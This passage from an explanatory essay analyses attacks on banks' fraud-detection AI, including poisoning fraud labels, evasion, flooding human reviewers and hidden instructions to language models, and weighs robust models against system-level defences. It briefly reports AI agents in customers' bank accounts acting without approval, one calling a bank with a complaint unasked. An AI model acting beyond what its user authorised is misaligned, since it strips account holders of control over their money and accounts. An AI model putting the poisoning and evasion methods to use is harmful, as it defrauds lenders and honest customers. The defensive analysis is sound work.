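The Indian attackers went further and moved money. CERT-In says they changed business records or approval relationships, then made payments through the normal process without raising any alert. This is almost the opposite of chaff. CERT-In did not publish the total loss, but the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, a government body, described the unauthorised transactions as "multi-crore" (a crore is 10 million rupees).

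AI made the attacks faster. In one campaign, CERT-In found that the time from first access to final impact had shrunk from days to a few hours. At that speed, a fraud team that reviews suspicious payments the next morning would be too late. CERT-In advises organisations to review the security of their business applications, critical records and user identities, and to prepare their monitoring for the misuse of trusted processes. CERT-In is a cybersecurity agency, so its advice mainly covers intrusions and includes little on the accuracy of fraud models.

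Break-ins could still make a later flooding attack easier. Stolen customer data make convincing fake identities cheaper to create. An intruder who can alter approval records might also be able to alter fraud labels, and would then not have to slowly borrow and repay loans to get records labelled "legitimate".

### Stress tests for the whole system

Zeng and colleagues' survey of attacks on financial AI lists 17 types across three stages: training and updating, everyday decisions, and monitoring after deployment. The attacks include poisoning, evasion, hidden instructions to language models, and deepfakes that defeat identity checks. The survey is a useful list of what could go wrong, but the number of entries doesn't indicate how often any of them happens. Three of the 17 concern federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. An attacker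 can't carry out those three just by sending a lender many applications.

The survey covers attacks that exploit how a model learns or makes decisions and excludes work on purely conventional cybersecurity, so its types of attack don't include overwhelming human reviewers. But Zeng and colleagues also call for stress tests throughout a financial system's life, and these could include reviewers.

A lender could test its system by replaying a month of old applications in a copy of it and adding 10,000 false ones a day. It would measure the model's errors, the waiting times, the labels that investigators assign under pressure, and the errors of the next model trained on those labels. Testing only the current model would miss most of the damage from the false applications. Outsiders would struggle to check the results because financial data are usually proprietary, a limitation that Zeng and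 colleagues acknowledge for the whole field.

### Do banks need robust models?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that most companies should improve the system around a model before they pay for a model designed to resist attacks. These models are usually less accurate on ordinary cases and can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train.

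They compare the expected cost of errors with an ordinary model and a robust one. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, $c_n$ the cost of an ordinary error and $c_a$ the cost of a successful attack. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If training costs are ignored, their equation implies that the robust model is worth having as long as it loses less accuracy than

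$$z=\frac{c_apA}{c_n(1-p)+c_ap}$$

With equal costs, the robust model can lose at most $pA$ in accuracy, where $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks and $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points.

However, the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. The attacker also controls $p$ and can change it with a flood. If 10,000 of 60,000 applications are attempts at evasion, the break-even loss is 15.8 points even with equal costs. Chaff doesn't count toward $p$, because it isn't meant to get a wrong score. Raff and colleagues accept that attacks can cost much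 more than ordinary errors, giving fraudulent loans as an example, and that fraud models are more likely targets than models for internal use. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare frauds, since a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate if 1% of cases are fraudulent.

They judge that an attacker with little or partial knowledge of the model could realistically carry out evasion but not poisoning. For evasion with partial knowledge, they cite success rates of 33% or less. The earlier experiments on fraud models found rates both well above and well below 33%, so there is probably no single typical rate.

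The judgement about poisoning seems too confident for banks. Raff and colleagues looked for real cases in which an attacker without full knowledge had poisoned a model and found none, but they excluded attacks that relied only on human effort. Spammers have repeatedly tried to mislead Gmail's filter with false reports, and MITRE's ATLAS now rates training data poisoning as "Realized". One defence Raff and colleagues propose is to sign each record and its label cryptographically, so that later changes are visible. This would help against an intruder who edits stored labels, but not in the Italian bank experiment, where the bank itself labelled new frauds as legitimate and would have signed the wrong labels.

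Other proposals suit a lender better. Raff and colleagues recommend restricting who can get a prediction, adding rules written by people, retraining regularly, and closely auditing randomly chosen decisions. If a lender audits 500 randomly chosen approvals and finds no frauds, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of its approvals are frauds that its auditors would recognise. At the lender with 50 investigators, these audits would use two and a half days of spare capacity. A flood leaves none, so the lender would have to reserve some for audits in advance.

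### When honest customers use agents

Restricting access to known customers works less well if they give their login details to AI agents. Customers had done this in most of the American cases that Axios reported, usually against their bank's rules. Some agents also seemed to act without customers' approval. One agent called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said most of the activity was "in no way cyberattacks". Morgan Stanley told CBS News it had not seen any unauthorised agents on its platforms. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* points out that the reports don't establish any financial losses.

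The known numbers are also small. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was voicing a worry about what might happen when he said of rogue agents that "there could be thousands of them". Figures from fraud teams on false alarms and missed frauds would be more informative than either remark.

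Even harmless agents make fraud harder to detect. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) cites a bank official who told Axios that banks have difficulty telling different agents apart and knowing whether a customer authorised an agent's actions. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, a general cause is that most agents use a person's or a service's existing credentials, so the records don't show who or what took an action.

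Suppose a bank has 100,000 logins a day, of which 100 are fraudulent, and software carries out 80 of the fraudulent ones. If only 20 honest logins are automated, 80% of automated logins are fraudulent, and the bank can reasonably block them. If customers' AI agents instead make 2% of honest logins, there are 1,998 honest automated logins, and only about 4% of automated logins are fraudulent. Automation is then no longer a good sign of fraud, even if the bank can detect it as well as before.

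Other signs of an attack also become less useful, because requests from thousands of customers who use the same assistant may come from the same network addresses and have similar timing and wording. A system that looks for Sybil identities could flag these customers as one attacker. A per-address limit would then lock many of them out, much as it did to the students in the hall of residence.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that a group of agents can overload a system while pursuing a legitimate goal. If 2,000 of the lender's 50,000 daily applicants used an assistant that submitted five versions of each application to find the best offer, the lender would receive 8,000 extra applications. At its usual flag rate of 2%, these would produce 160 extra alerts, which would take up most of the 200 spare reviews its investigators can do in a day. The five versions would also look like queries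 from someone searching for the model's decision boundary.

Mistaken complaints by agents could also corrupt the training data, though more slowly. If an agent wrongly disputes a payment and the bank accepts the complaint, the payment may be labeled as fraud. As calculated earlier, about a hundred wrong labels can be enough for a model with a low threshold to flag a group of honest customers. A popular assistant that misunderstood one type of payment could produce that many without an attacker.

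American banks have mostly responded by blocking outside agents from logging in or making payments. Citigroup allows read-only access through approved services, and Schwab is developing connections that let agents look up balances but not move money. These measures limit what a mistaken agent can do. They may also protect the banks' profits, because agents could move customers' idle cash to higher-interest accounts elsewhere, as Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* explains.

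Hammond and colleagues suggest permanent identifiers for agents, which would help defenders find suspicious patterns among them. If each customer's agent had its own identifier and login, a bank could limit the agent's requests, exclude its complaints from the training data until the customer confirms them, and switch it off without locking the customer out. A fraudster with many stolen identities could still register an agent for each one, because an identifier would not prove that the customer behind the agent is honest. If approved agents can do much less than a person with a password, some customers will probably keep giving agents their passwords, and the bank still will not be able to tell whether a login comes from the customer, the customer's agent or a thief.
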